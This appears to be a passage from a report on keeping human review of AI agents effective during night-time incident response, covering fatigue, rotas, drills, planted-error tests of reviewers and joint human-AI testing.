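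Holding a person who works alone accountable has had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Only the students who were not held accountable made more mistakes with the less reliable aid. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so a company can't assume that telling engineers they are responsible will have the same result.

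The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An engineer asked the next morning what she checked at 03:15 may be just as unreliable, even if she is honest, so a log of what was on her screen is better evidence.

Rotating reviewers may plausibly improve oversight, but this is largely untested. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. The approval fatigue among Anthropic's testers is a reason to try rotation. During an incident, however, each incoming reviewer has to get oriented, which took eight minutes in the earlier time budget.

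### Game days and drills

InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), which reports on a discussion hosted by Uptime Labs, recommends game days, simulations and regular exercises to replace the practice engineers lose when AI agents do the work. In a game day, a team handles a planned outage that is either simulated or caused on purpose. The recommendation is sensible, but the article gives no measurement of whether drills make engineers faster or more accurate.

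The Berlin experiments suggest several exercises for a drill. In separate exercises, the agent could name a wrong but plausible cause, fail to page anyone, or hand over a service it had already changed six times. At least one exercise should take place without the agent. Half a day every quarter for six engineers comes to 12 working days a year, plus the time to prepare the scenarios.

With few resources, a team can test whether its drills work by timing engineers on comparable sets of faults before and after a few months of exercises. Some engineers can start the exercises later to serve as a comparison group. Drills held in the afternoon are still weak evidence of how the same engineers perform at 2 a.m.

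### Rotas, pages and rest

The most direct way to prevent bad decisions at night is to hand the work to people for whom it is daytime. Palcuie's team at Anthropic hands over from London to California at 6 p.m., when it is usually 10 a.m. there. If California hands back at 10 p.m., when it is 6 a.m. in London, the two groups can cover the whole day in 12-hour shifts without anyone being on call between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. local time.

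Such a rota removes most of the sleep inertia and nearly all of the circadian low, so judging by the evidence about sleep, it should help more than any change to a screen. It requires enough people at both sites who know the system. Each engineer also handles fewer incidents. If a team of six that handled 60 a year becomes two teams of six, the average falls from ten each to five. Information can also get lost at the two daily handovers, as apparently happened at Enbridge.

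A company with only one site can pay someone to stay awake instead. This avoids sleep inertia, but not the circadian low or the long hours awake. For a service with one serious incident a month, a permanent night shift would be an expensive way to save a few minutes. Its staff would also spend most of the night watching screens while nothing happens.

Sending fewer pages protects sleep and saves attention for the pages that matter. In the conference talk *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, Redick (2026), an incident manager, says he has often seen teams waste minutes of an outage on false positives, but he draws on experience and presents no data. The risk of sending fewer pages is that the team, or an agent that triages its alerts, silences an alert the team needed.

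The team can measure this risk by having a rested person review a random sample of the silenced alerts the next day. If the reviewer finds no mistakes among *n* alerts, the true error rate is very likely below about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). After 300 alerts without a mistake, the rate is probably below 1 per cent, but an agent that silences 1,000 alerts a year could still be suppressing up to ten that should have woken someone.

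Engineers need rest after a night call because lost sleep makes them handle the next call worse. People who are short of sleep don't always feel it, so an engineer may turn down rest she needs. Making rest automatic is safer. For instance, anyone who was up for more than an hour could get the morning off, and a colleague could take the next night's pages. The company loses half a working day for each such call, which gives it a reason to fix whatever keeps causing the pages.

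Many risky changes can wait for daylight once a mitigation has stopped most of the harm. Suppose that at 03:30 the shop is running in its second data centre, and the slight slowdown costs $5 a minute. Leaving the permanent repair until 09:30 costs $1,800. If a botched repair would cost $500,000, waiting is worthwhile as long as a rested engineer is at least 0.4 percentage points less likely to botch it. If the slowdown cost $200 a minute, waiting would cost $72,000 and the risk would have to fall by more than 14 points, so the on-call engineer should probably go ahead with the repair that night.

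Companies often schedule planned changes at night because fewer customers are online, so each minute of failure does less damage. But a failure also lasts longer when the engineer has to wake up first. If she needs 24 minutes to restore service at night and 12 at her desk by day, the daytime change is safer as long as each minute of failure does less than twice as much damage by day. Early weekday mornings are favourable on both counts, because staff are at work and traffic is still low.

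### Why an approval rate cannot show that review works

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are reviewing an agent's proposals well at night. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are right. A reviewer who rejects exactly the five wrong ones has the same 95% approval rate as a reviewer who rejects five at random without reading any.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
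|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong proposals caught, on average | 5 | 0.25 |
| Right proposals rejected, on average | 0 | 4.75 |

Each proposal that the random reviewer rejects has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so five rejections catch 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrong proposals on average. The random reviewer catches none about 77 per cent of the time. The approval rate is identical because it depends only on the number of rejections, not on whether they were justified.

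A trend in the approval rate is also ambiguous. If approvals rise from 90 to 97 per cent over a year, the agent may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues propose also checking whether people spend less time per review while approving just as much, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect and may give an early warning. But engineers also get faster with experience, and no test based on clicks would have detected the problem with the Berlin students who looked at the right readings without taking them in.

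The important figures are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the share of right proposals that she rejects by mistake. A team can't calculate the catch rate from its ordinary records, because nobody knows how many wrong proposals went through unnoticed.

### Planted errors

The team can measure the catch rate by changing realistic proposals so that they are wrong and recording whether the reviewer rejects them. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and suggest that missed ones could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Similarly, airport X-ray machines already insert fake images of weapons into pictures of baggage, because people who rarely find a threat become bad at finding one.

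The same pool should also contain unusual proposals that are correct. Otherwise an engineer who rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score. The team should randomly assign proposals to day or night so that the night ones aren't harder. It should also record how long the engineer has been awake.

The main difficulty in testing is the small number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 17 of 20, the catch rate is 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 per cent. If they catch 17 of 20 by day and 13 of 20 at night, a difference at least that large would occur about 27 per cent of the time even if the hour made no difference. The team would need about 70 planted errors by day and 70 at night to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 85 to 65 per cent. At two night tests a week, that takes about eight months. A small team therefore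 cannot realistically score every hour separately, and would do better to compare two or three broad periods and pool its results with other teams.

Planted errors also change how people review. Like the Berlin students, an engineer who has just missed one will probably check the next proposals better. This is useful as training, but later results then come from a team that is watching for tests. The first planted error each person meets therefore gives the best estimate of how they reviewed before.

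Planting errors in a live incident is dangerous. If the engineer approves the bad proposal, another control must stop it from running, and that control can fail. If she spots the error, she may spend ten minutes of a real outage investigating an invented problem, at $8,000 by the earlier figures. A false diagnosis could enter the incident record, where a colleague or another agent might act on it. Engineers who know that some of the agent's evidence is fake may also start to dismiss real evidence.

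This monitoring also reduces trust between staff and employer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could reuse the scores to judge performance. They also expect Goodhart's law to apply, meaning that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Engineers might learn to recognise planted proposals by their style without getting better at finding real errors. Showing each engineer their own scores privately, and managers only a score for the whole team, keeps the individual feedback that made pairs effective and removes some of the reasons to game the scores.

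If a team uses planted errors on the live system at all, it should keep them to routine approvals with no outage under way, block the action in advance, and tell the engineer about the error as soon as she has decided. For everything else, simulations are safer. The team can replay an old incident with its real graphs and logs and alter only the agent's conclusion. People may take more care than usual because they know a simulation isn't real, so the results probably overstate their performance somewhat. But most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command even though they knew they were being evaluated.

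Testing at night can disrupt the sleep that the team is trying to protect. Control-room operators are awake anyway and can do a ten-minute replay during a quiet spell, provided that a colleague watches the system. An engineer who has dealt with a real page could do one before going back to bed, though much of her sleep inertia may have worn off by then. Only a test that wakes people can measure performance in the first few minutes after waking. A handful of volunteers with the next day off could provide some data, but not the 70 results that a firm comparison requires.

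### Testing people and AI together

Planted errors test how a reviewer handles wrong proposals. A company also needs to know how much an agent helps when it is right, and whether people would have done better without it. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) proposes a procedure for measuring both, called Joint Activity Testing. People work through increasingly difficult cases with and without the AI, including cases where the AI performs well, cases where it is mediocre and cases where it fails. The researchers report results separately for each of these groups. They applied the method to the nurses whose judgement suffered badly from misleading predictions.

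A test of on-call work could replay incidents to engineers by day and at night. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of incidents in which the engineer chooses a suitable action.

| Agent's diagnosis | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 70 | 60 |
| Right | 95 | 93 |
| Partly right | 75 | 62 |
| Wrong | 45 | 25 |

Suppose the agent is right 87 per cent of the time, partly right 8 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. Engineers with the agent then choose well in about 91 per cent of incidents by day and 87 per cent at night. On average, the agent appears to help a great deal and the hour appears to matter little, but a wrong diagnosis at night cuts the engineer's chance of choosing well from 60 to 25 per cent (last row). If the agent is wrong mostly in the rare incidents that can destroy data, the company should give that drop more weight than the average.

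An engineer can't usefully handle the same incident twice, so each engineer should see every incident once, with the conditions for each incident rotated among them. Eight engineers with 16 incidents each would produce 128 results, or 16 for each cell of the table. That is enough to detect a collapse like the one in the last row, but not to measure a difference of five points.

Testing the agent alone would miss these effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work, but only 29.6 per cent of the other's, to reach the same reliability of 76 per cent. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could have a third more work to review, some of it at night.

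Asking the engineers is no substitute either. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods cite a 2025 study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

Morey, Rayo and Woods say that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict how they will perform. They developed the method, and their claim is stronger than their evidence, since a simulation can also mislead. They acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI and takes expertise to plan and analyse, and they are writing software and a guide to make it easier. Testing is more expensive still if the agent's model changes every few months,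 because results for the old version may not hold for the new one. A team could repeat a small set of the most dangerous cases after each update and save the full test for major changes.

They also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. If engineers follow an agent's wrong diagnosis of a failed cache, teaching the agent about caches fixes only that case. It is more useful to learn why the engineers didn't notice the error, and whether a different display, a rested colleague or a pause before the repair would have let them recover.
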